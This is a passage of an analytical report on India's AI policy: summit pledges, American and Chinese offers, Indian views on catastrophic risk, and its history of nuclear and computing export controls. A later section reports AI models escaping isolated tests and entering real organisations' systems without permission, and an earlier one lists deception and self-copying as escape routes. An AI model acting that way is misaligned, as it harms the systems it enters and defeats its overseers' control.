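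These promises are very different from those that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024. Those companies pledged to set limits on severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks within those limits. But testing in more languages is still relevant to safety. Researchers at Brown University showed in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, often answered harmful requests in Zulu or Scots Gaelic that it would refuse in English. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, credit the pledge on multilingual testing to years of research and advocacy, but note that it is not binding.

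None of the main texts from these summits creates a legal obligation for India or anyone else.

| Text | Who accepted it | Most specific content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperation on understanding frontier risks | Statement of principle |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk | Statement of principle and intent |
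| Paris statement, 2025 | India, China and more than 50 others | Narrowing inequalities in AI between countries | Statement of principle |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Cheaper and wider access to AI resources | Statement of principle |
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, 2026 | The declaration's endorsers "take note" of it | A framework for promoting access | Voluntary framework |
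| New Delhi company commitments, 2026 | International and Indian AI companies | Data on AI use, and tests in more languages | Voluntary pledge |

### Who would pay

The summit can be criticised for putting almost nothing behind the idea of sharing. Fortune called it "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". According to NewsX (2026), Vaishnaw called the summit a "grand success" and said that India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments. But companies will spend that money on data centres and other infrastructure in India, which may well widen access for Indians but does nothing for Egypt or Kenya. The Paris summit had at least launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, with $400 million in initial pledges.

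Some people at the summit tried to quantify the need. Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technologist, presented estimates in hours of computing time at a session described in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. Krishnan, of India's IT ministry, announced that India would share its AI infrastructure and models with other countries of the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships*. This was the closest the Indian government came to pledging resources rather than asking others for them.

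In mid-May, three months after the summit, MAITRI was still a plan. Garg said that the organisers had yet to discuss its architecture, choose its first uses or sign up early partners, and that he hoped for something tangible "over the next few months". They had not settled its funding. Governments, companies, charities and development agencies would each contribute what money, technology or expertise they could. He left cross-border data transfers to each country's own laws, to be dealt with once the project was working.

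That last answer follows from India's position on data, but it creates a problem for the platform, which needs countries to share their datasets. Other governments can claim the same freedom to restrict transfers that India does. Sharing models and computing time would be easier, because a borrower need not receive anyone's personal data.

The company pledges have a clearer deadline. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the companies are to publish their findings on AI use by the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, and to report progress through channels such as the reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process. These reports may be useful to a labour ministry, but they will not increase its access to chips.

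Critics also dislike how much the summit relied on large companies. Fortune reported that many people had hoped the summit would help middle powers stop a few American and Chinese firms from keeping most of AI's benefits. Asking those same firms to choose their own promises was an odd way to pursue that goal. Still, the firms own much of what India wants to spread, and the summit could not transfer it without their consent.

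The organisers' better defence is that diffusion matters more than frontier research. Kavita Bhatia, the chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, argued in an opinion piece that the summit had turned global AI governance away from concentrated resources and towards "democratic diffusion", according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* (2026). Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) makes the economic argument that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that countries gain more in the long run from using such technologies widely than from inventing them. On this view, India can do well without the world's best model as long as its farmers, clinics and small firms have access to a good one.

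The Ash Center points out that nobody has settled how to measure diffusion. The measure could be the number of users, the number of local businesses building on AI or the share of the economy that uses it. These could give different results, since a country might have hundreds of millions of people using a foreign chatbot but hardly any local businesses building on AI. Until the charter's supporters pick a measure, it is hard to see how anyone could show that it had failed.

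### American and Chinese offers

The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in the same week that its delegation rejected global rules. Kratsios (2026), the White House science adviser who led the delegation, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The two positions are compatible because the declaration sets no rules, but Kratsios also advised countries against joining "purely symbolic" efforts.

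Kratsios also argued for wider access, saying that policies focused on safety and "speculative risks" protect established companies and keep developing countries from taking full part in the AI economy. He proposed that those countries buy American technology. US export and development agencies would help finance their purchases, a new branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers, and another programme would bring their leading companies into the American supply chain. He told delegates that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country, but that "strategic autonomy alongside rapid AI adoption is achievable", a view close to the Indian government's own.

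He said of the infrastructure American companies could provide, "They build it; it's yours." Four months later, his government issued its order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A country with its own data centre full of American chips would have kept the building and chips but lost access to those models. The order weakened the American offer more than any argument from the delegates in Delhi could have.

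Kratsios also warned against letting AI become like nuclear power, a source of abundance that he said the world had abandoned because of an atmosphere of fear. Indians could reply that export rules, which Washington did much to create, kept most foreign reactors and fuel out of their country for about thirty years.

Most governments did not share Kratsios's view of global institutions. The week before he spoke, the United States had forced a recorded vote in the UN General Assembly on appointing 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI, which it called a "significant overreach". The Assembly approved the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that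 includes India, regretted the vote and called for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in governing AI. Mexico also regretted the vote, and Iran said that developing countries must have a voice. These governments agree with Kratsios that development comes first, but they conclude that they need more say in global rules rather than fewer rules.

China has tried to meet both demands. Its delegate in Delhi, Vice Minister Chen Jiachang, presented President Xi Jinping's plan for global AI governance and promised support for the Global South, according to I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University. According to ThePrint, Chinese commentators saw the invitation to Beijing as a way for India to balance its closer ties with Washington and present itself as a third pole in AI.

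In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body outside the UN system. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia (Caixin Global, 2026). Of these five, all but Pakistan had endorsed India's New Delhi Declaration in February. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and a Chinese weather-warning tool for 30 countries (Fortune, 2026). These promises are modest but, unlike those in the New Delhi Declaration, they are quantified.

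India and China are competing for the same audience. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, published by the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, interprets Beijing's offer as an attempt to become the leader that other countries look to for AI norms. It lists China's promotion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as part of that strategy. The motive may be self-interested, but a downloaded model is a fairly secure form of access because no government can switch it off from abroad, although users still need chips to run it.

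### Access before limits

India prefers to have these arguments at the United Nations. IANS (2026) reported that Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, said such talks "must take place" at the UN when he spoke at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. India took a similar position at Osaka, where it insisted on the World Trade Organization as the forum. India gives up less by making this choice in Geneva, because the Dialogue was set up for discussion and cannot bind any government, although Singh called it a "deciding forum". Its second session will be held in New York in May 2027.

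The UN's scientific panel also has an Indian member, Balaraman Ravindran, who founded the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The UN chose the panel's 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*, published by the United Nations in India. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Ravindran does not speak for the Indian government. The panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities and risks, and presented its annual report to the Geneva meeting.

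Singh's speech is also the best official guide to what India means by putting access first. The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse* quotes him as saying that for the Global South to take a meaningful part in AI governance, "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps". He probably meant that countries need their own experts and infrastructure to negotiate as equals, and that richer countries should help them get these. That would make access a condition for a fair treaty and give India something specific to ask for in return for signing one. Read strictly, his words would rule out new limits until poorer countries had caught up, which could take decades. But he also called for human oversight of AI and warned against letting "technology outrun diplomacy", so he is unlikely to have wanted diplomacy to wait.

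Sharing a technology can make it harder to limit later, as India's nuclear history shows. Canada supplied the CIRUS reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India then used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. An open-weight model would be harder to recall than a reactor because people can copy it.

Much of the AI the Indian government wants to spread carries little of this danger. Its examples include pest warnings for farmers, help with reading medical scans, and Bhashini, a translation service that covers more than 36 languages. None of these requires a frontier model, so a treaty could restrict the most dangerous systems without affecting these uses. But neither the government's definition of democratising AI nor the New Delhi Declaration distinguishes frontier models from other AI, and India's pursuit of Mythos suggests it wants access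 to both.

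## Indian views on catastrophic AI risk

The main reason to treat frontier models differently from other AI is that they might cause a catastrophe. Indians who write about AI disagree over how seriously to take that possibility. Some think talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Others accept the danger but suspect that the leading countries and companies will use it as a reason to hold everyone else back. A smaller number want governments to agree on limits.

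There is little published Indian opinion on catastrophic AI risk, and most of it comes from newspaper columnists, a few think tanks and short remarks by ministers. Indian military writing on AI deals mostly with drones, targeting and surveillance. The Principal Scientific Adviser's office has written more about access to AI, and about building legal safeguards into software, than about losing control of AI.

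Think tanks also publish people who disagree with each other, so one article is weak evidence of the institution's own view. Carnegie India has published a piece in which R. Shashank Reddy dismisses existential risk, a 2024 commentary on the dangers of concentrated computing power, and the collection by Singh and colleagues, which includes an essay called "The AI Safety Journey From Bletchley to Delhi". The Centre for Communication Governance, at a Delhi law university, helped to organise a discussion of red lines for AI during the February summit, according to IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South*. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI Literature Review* (2026) has a section on AI safety and comes from a project linked to the centre, but it carries a notice that it does not represent the centre's views.

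### Present harms first

In a 2017 article in the newspaper Mint, Reddy, then an analyst at Carnegie India, argued against worrying about extinction. He wrote that AI was not going to go "rogue" and turn on humans, "at least in the near future". He argued that talk of a "theoretical existential risk" should not blind policymakers to "very real issues", such as the surveillance and predictive policing he expected from China's national AI plan.

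This argument has more force in India than in richer countries, because the Indian state has fewer specialists to spare and some of the harm has already happened. In 2024, journalists from the Reporters' Collective and Al Jazeera found that a data-matching system in the state of Telangana had wrongly deprived thousands of poor people of their subsidised food. Officials could have prevented that with ordinary checks and a working appeals process. Nobody knows what would prevent a superintelligent system from escaping human control, or whether anyone will build one, so fixing the ration system looks like a better use of specialists' time.

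Rudra Chaudhuri, the director of Carnegie India, said in December 2025 that discussions in the United States and China often revolve around superintelligence, while India concentrates on AI's "real-world impact today" (Lokmat Times' *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025)). He was describing the government's priorities, and his remark does not imply that he thinks superintelligence is impossible. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say that India is not yet pushing the frontier, so wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern.

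India's distance from the AI frontier makes an Indian company less likely to cause a disaster, but it does not protect Indians from one that starts elsewhere.

It is also hard to show that extreme risk has distracted the Indian government from anything. In January 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, argued that India had no dedicated body to assess extreme AI risks from a national security perspective, according to StratNews Global's *Paper Flags AI’s Emerging National Security Risks*. If that is right, officials can't have been spending much time on the subject. A better version of the argument is that if India does set up such a body, it should not take the staff from work on welfare, policing and fraud.

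### A real danger and a convenient excuse

Many Indian commentators accept that advanced AI is dangerous but distrust the people warning about it. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suggest that the company leaders who now want a slower pace may have self-serving reasons, but add that dismissing the danger "can be catastrophic". The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that is ahead benefits from rules that stop others from catching up, and warnings about its products' power are also a kind of advertising.

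Indian writers often treat the concentration of AI as a danger in itself. Ajay Kumar, in Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), gives equal weight to superintelligence and to "its concentration in just two countries". The 2024 Carnegie India commentary argued that a global compact should recognise the risks of leaving chips, skilled workers and cloud services with a few mostly Western corporations. After the American order of June 2026, some writers added the risk of losing a supplier. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) presents frontier AI as both a systemic operational risk and a geopolitical risk.

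The June order is probably the best evidence that a government will use safety as a reason to restrict foreigners in particular. The reported way around Fable 5's safeguards would work just as well for an American, but the order covered only foreign nationals. A defender could say that foreign intelligence services were the main concern, but the order would still penalize a hospital in Chennai for a risk it had nothing to do with.

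Indian officials have been more restrained than the columnists. Krishnan, of the IT ministry, said after his talks in Washington, "We can't have abrupt cut-offs." *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, reports that an American official, Jacob Helberg, offered a gradual release of models to trusted partners. In July, Krishnan even cited the American restrictions as a sign of progress. The United States had been the most vocal opponent of AI regulation, he said, and its new limits on access to frontier models showed "how the thinking has evolved" (Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026)).

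Krishnan objected to unreliable access and did not say the risk was invented. He may have been tactful because he still needed American approval for access to Mythos, but his remarks are a reason not to assume that Indian officials see every safety measure from Washington as another form of nuclear apartheid.

In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a 2026 column for The Pioneer, Mithun MK warns that an AI pause must not become "a device for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead". He still wants India to propose one, provided it comes with wider access to computing and local-language systems. Without these, he argues, it would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

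### The case for common limits

The Strategic Foresight Group has done the most detailed Indian work in favour of international limits. Its *Existential Risks* (2026) links extreme AI risk to nuclear war. A model could escape control by deceiving people, copying itself or improving itself. It could also help someone make weapons of mass destruction. A fault or sabotage in the AI systems that advise commanders could set off a nuclear war.

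The nuclear danger is less remote for India than for most countries. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not retaliate. The accident did not involve AI, but missiles cross that border in minutes, so commanders relying on a faulty AI system would have very little time to notice an error.

In July 2026 the group launched a longer report in Geneva calling for a global compact. Its president, Sundeep Waslekar, was the principal author. Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* lists the four dangers that it says most governments recognise: attacks on critical infrastructure, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that humans may be unable to control. The report proposes:

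- a common threshold for extra safety measures, at around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model;
- safety tests before a company releases an advanced model;
- mandatory reports of serious incidents, such as the theft of a model, within about 72 hours.

Waslekar says he is not asking for a global regulator. The limits he proposes are fairly mild, because a company could still build the world's most powerful model if it passed the tests and reported its accidents. That makes them easier for governments to accept, but they would do little if the danger arises during training, before anyone runs the tests.

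The group argues for acting early because some failures allow no second chance. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* illustrates this with a story from the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and scientists concluded that the chance was extremely small. The story supports checking before acting when the worst outcome is irreversible. It offers less guidance on AI, because the physicists could calculate how heat spreads through air, and nobody has an equivalent calculation for a model that can deceive its makers. Waslekar concludes that governments should be more careful because they cannot measure the risk, while a sceptic will conclude that the risk is too vague to guide policy.

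*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, includes India among the powers whose positions on catastrophic AI risk are converging, because it has issued guidance. That is a generous reading, since India's guidance is voluntary, whereas Brazil and South Korea have passed laws.

Ajay Kumar wants India to first write domestic rules under which tests and oversight become stricter as a system becomes more capable, much as laboratories handle more dangerous pathogens under tighter biosafety levels. He also wants the government to pay for people who can test models and study how they work. After that, he wants India to promote common safeguards among countries outside the American and Chinese camps, and to push the United States and China towards principles that everyone can accept.

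Kumar's evidence is weaker than his proposal. He opens with the prospect of extinction "perhaps within this decade" and supports it with a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mithun MK mentions the same warning but writes that no government should base policy on one researcher's worst case. Mithun MK's own argument is that AI systems have repeatedly broken out of tests, which is stronger evidence because it does not depend on a forecast.

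Other Indians take the danger seriously without proposing a treaty. The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and India’s Industrial Strategy* calls superintelligent models the biggest threat from AI and says it would be unwise for India to "sleepwalk into AI adoption". *India's AI Gambit*, published by NatStrat, a Delhi think tank led by the retired ambassador and former deputy national security adviser Pankaj Saran, recommends working procedures to deal with "out of control" AI systems. The same list of recommendations includes doubling the country's computing clusters by 2028. India could do both, but a government that wants twice as many chips will closely scrutinize any agreement that involves counting them.

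V. Anantha Nageswaran, the Indian government's chief economic adviser, raised the possibility of human extinction from AI in print as early as 2023. That May, he and Aparajita Tripathi wrote that humans would probably outlive the predicted doomsday scenarios. The film *Oppenheimer* prompted them to return to the subject in August, when they wrote in *Artificial vs human intelligence* (Nageswaran and Tripathi, 2023) that the outcome depends on how far people allow the technology "to enslave us". The newspaper column did not set policy, but it shows that the idea was familiar near the top of the government well before 2026.

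### Who pays for delay, and who is exposed

Indians who oppose slowing AI down often say that doing so would hurt poor people. A two-year delay in medical AI might do much more harm to someone in a village without a good doctor than to a patient who already has one. This is a strong argument against delaying the use of existing models, but a weaker one against limiting the largest new models, since clinics could keep using what they have. Such a limit would still have a downside for India, because today's cheap models depend on methods that companies first developed for frontier models. Slower progress on frontier models would eventually slow improvements in the cheap models that villages could use.

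Misuse of AI may also do more harm in poorer countries. In 2022 a cyberattack forced the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi, India's best-known public hospital, to work on paper for about two weeks. Many smaller hospitals have weaker defences and no staff who can restore their systems. The Observer Research Foundation's brief *A Framework for Effective Risk Assessment of AI-Biotechnology Convergence* warns that people could misuse AI tools in biology with "catastrophic global consequences". It also credits these tools with helping to develop vaccines, so it asks for careful assessment rather than a general ban. An engineered disease would be particularly dangerous in India, where hospitals ran out of oxygen during the Covid wave of 2021.

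An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argues that whether a threat is existential depends on how exposed and vulnerable a society is, as well as on the threat itself. A shock that a rich country survives could therefore destroy a poorer one, even without superintelligence. On this basis, the essay calls for more attention to present and near-future risks in the Global South. But greater vulnerability is also a reason for India to want fewer dangerous models, including ones that American and Chinese companies have not yet built.

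Exposure to attack also gives India a reason to seek access to AI models, as it did with Mythos. A limit that kept such models from both criminals and Indian defenders might leave the country worse off, at least while some criminals got around it.

### Would Indian restraint change anything?

Indian restraint would have almost no direct effect at present because, as Ajay Kumar accepts, India has no frontier capability to restrain. A person quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026) suggests that even American restraint might not be enough, because "if the US stops then maybe China will go ahead".

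India's position could change fairly soon, depending on where negotiators set the threshold. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at about 40% of their top speed, would need between nine and ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the lower of the Strategic Foresight Group's two figures. In October Vaishnaw, the IT minister, put the government's demand at 10,000 chips under a planned five-year supply agreement, and NatStrat counts 38,000 in India's existing clusters. If all 38,000 matched the H100 and worked on one model, they would reach the lower figure in under three months and the upper figure, 10²⁷, in about two years. These are best-case estimates, because the chips are of mixed types and serve many users. A threshold of 10²⁶ could therefore affect Indian developers within a few years, while one of 10²⁷ would take longer to have much effect on India.

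Supporters of Indian leadership emphasize influence more than chips. India has more AI users than almost any other country, and NatStrat suggests using that market to win "reciprocity and compliance" from foreign companies. This could plausibly work for setting conditions on AI sold in India, such as safety tests in Indian languages, but it is less plausible that a company would stop training a model altogether to please Indian customers.

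India's diplomatic record is not very encouraging either. The nuclear powers ignored Rajiv Gandhi's 1988 disarmament plan, even though India was offering to give up a real weapons option. On AI, it would be offering to give up much less. India may have a better chance as a go-between, because it talks to both Washington and Beijing and belongs with China to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. China's participation is essential. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* notes that the Global Partnership on AI left China out, which reduced the reach of its norms.

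### What Indians tell pollsters

Very little polling covers what Indians think about catastrophic AI risk. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries. Only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, among the lowest shares in the survey, but 89% trusted their country to regulate its use effectively, the highest share. Respondents who had heard little about AI may simply have been expressing trust in the government. Pew also asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned, but none of these questions mentioned extinction, loss of control or a treaty.

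There is even less evidence about what Indian experts think. In 2024 Carnegie India published a study of how Indian officials, companies and others felt about AI regulation in general. It is useful for understanding how the government's views changed, but it is not a poll and does not give the percentage of people who fear a catastrophe. There is not enough evidence to say whether most Indian experts dismiss the danger or accept it.

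### After the break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. It has since disclosed a fourth. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that safety work could catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

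Indian commentators responded within weeks. On 14 September, Mithun MK complained in his column that the declaration BRICS leaders had just issued in New Delhi recognised AI's risks without restraining frontier development. Diplomats usually settle such texts in advance, so the omission is little evidence of how the governments reacted to the news. On 18 September, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the Indian government to use the moment to shape AI safety through legislation. Ajay Kumar's column followed on 1 October.

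The break-ins gave these people better examples and a larger audience, but may not have changed their minds. The Strategic Foresight Group and The India Forum had published similar warnings before July, and none of the September columnists mentions changing their mind.

The government's position on AI regulation has changed since 2023. In April that year it told parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, although, according to the Carnegie India study, the IT ministry published plans for regulating "high-risk AI systems" at around the same time. In December 2025 the government told the upper house that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. On 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month.

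According to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026), the paper would cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders and skills. Vaishnaw called safety "the most important point", but he meant safety in the use of AI and did not mention models escaping control. He also said that industry must take primary responsibility. Deccan Chronicle's *Vaishnaw Warns Of Global Turbulence From AI Disruptions, Financial Risks* (2026) reported that the following week he warned of economic turbulence from AI and from high debt in rich countries.

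On 23 October, Vaishnaw went further and said that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He wanted human oversight across AI systems, and he urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)). He very likely counts India among them, since Indian ministers like to cite a Stanford index that ranks it third. If so, he was proposing that a small group of leading states, including India, write the principles first. That proposal is closer to Jaswant Singh's "Join the Club" than to Trivedi's demand that the same rules bind everyone.

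Vaishnaw did not explain what had changed his mind. The Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026) connected the planned law with worldwide alarm over models that break their controls and act in secret. The timing fits, but Krishnan was already talking about a "well-calibrated set of rules" on 19 July, before Anthropic had disclosed any of its cases, and he pointed to American restrictions on frontier models. Deepfakes had also been a political problem in India for years. The break-ins may have sped up a move toward regulation that the government had already begun.

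The consultation paper did not appear in November. On 6 December the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Indian officials are evidently following frontier AI closely, but the paper could be delayed for a long time if they wait for the pace of change to slow.

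## What technology denial did to India's earlier programmes

Indian suspicion of limits on AI draws on a history of what officials call technology denial, meaning foreign export controls and sanctions that withhold advanced technology from India. In the usual account, foreign governments held India back for decades, and Indian engineers responded by building what they could not buy. Vijay Bhatkar, who led India's first big supercomputer project, argues in Outlook India's *Vijay Bhatkar, Scientist* that great nations do not rest on borrowed technology.

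According to this account, controls both delayed India and made it self-reliant. The delays were real, although Indian decisions caused some of them. The evidence for self-reliance is patchier, because India often replaced one foreign supplier with another.

### The group that grew out of the 1974 test

Less than three months after India's 1974 nuclear test, Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, began organising what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. He admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards on India's heavy water had been "lousy". According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), he preferred a small, discreet meeting of the main exporters to a large public conference. The group's founders were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada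 and Japan.

France was the hardest country to recruit. It had not signed the NPT either, and its diplomats feared that countries without nuclear industries would see the group as a "cartel". Kissinger won them over by promising that the group would act only by consensus, the rule that China now uses to keep India out. The group's 1975 guidelines required inspections only of exported items because France would not agree to inspections of the buyer's entire nuclear programme.

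*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), which draws on British archives, reports that the members also discussed admitting customer countries, which could have included India and Pakistan, but reached no decision. The group stopped meeting after September 1977. It resumed in March 1991, mainly because Iraq's secret nuclear programme had been discovered. The group therefore had little to do with India's difficulties in the 1980s, which came mostly from national laws, above all American ones.

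### Fuel for Tarapur

Tarapur's two American reactors opened in 1969. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply them with enriched uranium until 1993, and India accepted inspections there. But in 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full safeguards a condition of nuclear exports.

Indian ministers replied that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement signed in 1963. P. V. Narasimha Rao, the foreign minister, said Washington had released two more shipments of fuel in 1980, only one of which arrived (Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982)). In July 1982 the Americans proposed that France supply the fuel instead, on the 1963 terms. France then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993. Rao rejected this, but the governments evidently resolved the disagreement, since France supplied the fuel for the next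 decade.

France stopped supplying uranium in 1993 and indicated that it might continue if India signed the NPT, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). India turned to China and later to Russia. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Russia stopped deliveries in 2004 under pressure from the suppliers' group, then resumed them in 2006. Russia still supplied all the enriched pellets for the two reactors in 2022, according to Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022).

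Tarapur thus kept running on other countries' fuel, though at reduced power. Business India (1993) blames an American embargo on spare parts for the fall in each reactor's capacity from 210 megawatts to 160. Leaking steam generators also contributed, but they would have been easier to repair with the manufacturer's help. Indian engineers developed a substitute fuel containing plutonium recovered from used fuel and loaded some of it in the 1990s, but it never replaced the imports.

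Canada's withdrawal after the 1974 test is better evidence for self-reliance. Indian engineers completed the reactor that Canada left unfinished in Rajasthan by 1981, then adapted its design for most of the country's later power reactors. But Canada had already taught them the design, and they still needed foreign heavy water, which these reactors use to sustain the nuclear reaction. *India Nuclear Milestones*, published by the Wisconsin Project, an American group critical of India's nuclear programme, states that India smuggled heavy water from the Soviet Union, China and Norway through a German broker between 1982 and 1987.

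### The Cray that India did get

In October 1987, the United States agreed to sell India a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, though a weaker one than India wanted. *C-DAC's PARAM* (Kuvelkar 2019), however, says that India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 after the United States denied it a Cray for this purpose.

The negotiations were slow because American officials feared that the machine could help design nuclear weapons or that its technology would reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor reported in December 1986 that the two sides had tentatively agreed on safeguards after a year of deadlock. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that Washington refused to sell a two-processor model but approved a single-processor one for $20 million. The sale came with strict conditions, and the machine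 remained under American security until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram, *Fray over Cray*, 1996).

A second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, never arrived. The company built the $10 million machine, but American officials argued for two years over how to prevent its use in weapons work, and India withdrew from the deal in December 1992. Auerbach (1993) reported in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* that the machine was still in a Wisconsin factory three months later. Its technology was eleven years old, and it had no other buyer.

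By then C-DAC had built the PARAM, which linked up to 256 ordinary processors to work on parts of a problem at the same time. The centre delivered it in August 1991, on time and within its budget of 375 million rupees. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* converts the budget to about $12 million, but at the exchange rates of 1988 to 1991 it was worth over $20 million, roughly the price of the weather Cray. For that money India got a design it could reproduce and about 200 trained scientists and engineers. A PARAM cost customers around $350,000, and C-DAC had sold 30 by 1996.

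The machine was less powerful than its reputation suggested. In theory it could do a billion calculations a second, but Patnaik found that it managed between 100 and 200 million in real use. It also depended on foreign chips, first from Inmos, a British company, and later from Intel. Patnaik writes that "only the chips were imported" and that C-DAC developed everything else itself. Down To Earth's *Giga-hit or mega-flop?*, a contemporary review of a 1998 model that was republished in 2015, praised the cheap hardware but noted that each buyer had to pay for customised software and that American machines were ten times faster.

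Americans on both sides of the argument thought the PARAM proved them right. A Cray executive told Auerbach that Washington had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, answered that a man's ability to make his own pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. That is a fair defence of withholding the best machines, but the second Cray was an ageing model. Nobody could keep Indian weapons scientists off an Indian computer, as guards had kept them off the first Cray.

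Without the controls, India would probably have bought several Crays and spent less on C-DAC. Indian engineers might well have built something like the PARAM anyway, perhaps a few years later, because linked processors were replacing Cray's older designs worldwide. The controls also protected C-DAC from competition. When the United States relaxed them and new Crays went on sale in India in 1996, Bhatkar questioned whether opening the market was wise.

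### The cryogenic engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives more thrust per kilogram than other common rocket propellants. India wanted one for the upper stage of a rocket that could carry its two-tonne communications satellites, which it was paying foreigners to launch.

India's own decisions had delayed its work on cryogenic rocket engines by years before any government refused to sell it the technology. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) started a project on these engines in 1971 and soon abandoned it. In the mid-1970s it turned down a French offer of the technology for 10 million rupees. When ISRO asked again a decade later, the price had risen a thousandfold. ISRO estimated that developing an engine on its own would take about 15 years, and that importing the technology would cut this to six.

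In January 1991 Glavkosmos, a Soviet space agency, agreed to supply two complete rocket stages and the technology to make more for 2.35 billion rupees. The deal clearly broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, set up by the United States and six allies in 1987, which also covered space rockets. One ISRO official, S. Chandrashekhar, warned that American sanctions were inevitable and that the Soviet Union would give way. "But no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me," he later said in an interview quoted in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

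The United States imposed two years of sanctions on both agencies in May 1992. In 1993 it offered Russia $400 million in space station contracts and a share of the commercial launch market. Russia then withdrew the technology transfer and sold India seven finished stages instead. They cost about 4 billion rupees in total, according to Lok Sabha's *Import of Cryogenic Engines* (2010). That was 70% more than the original contract, partly because the rupee had fallen.

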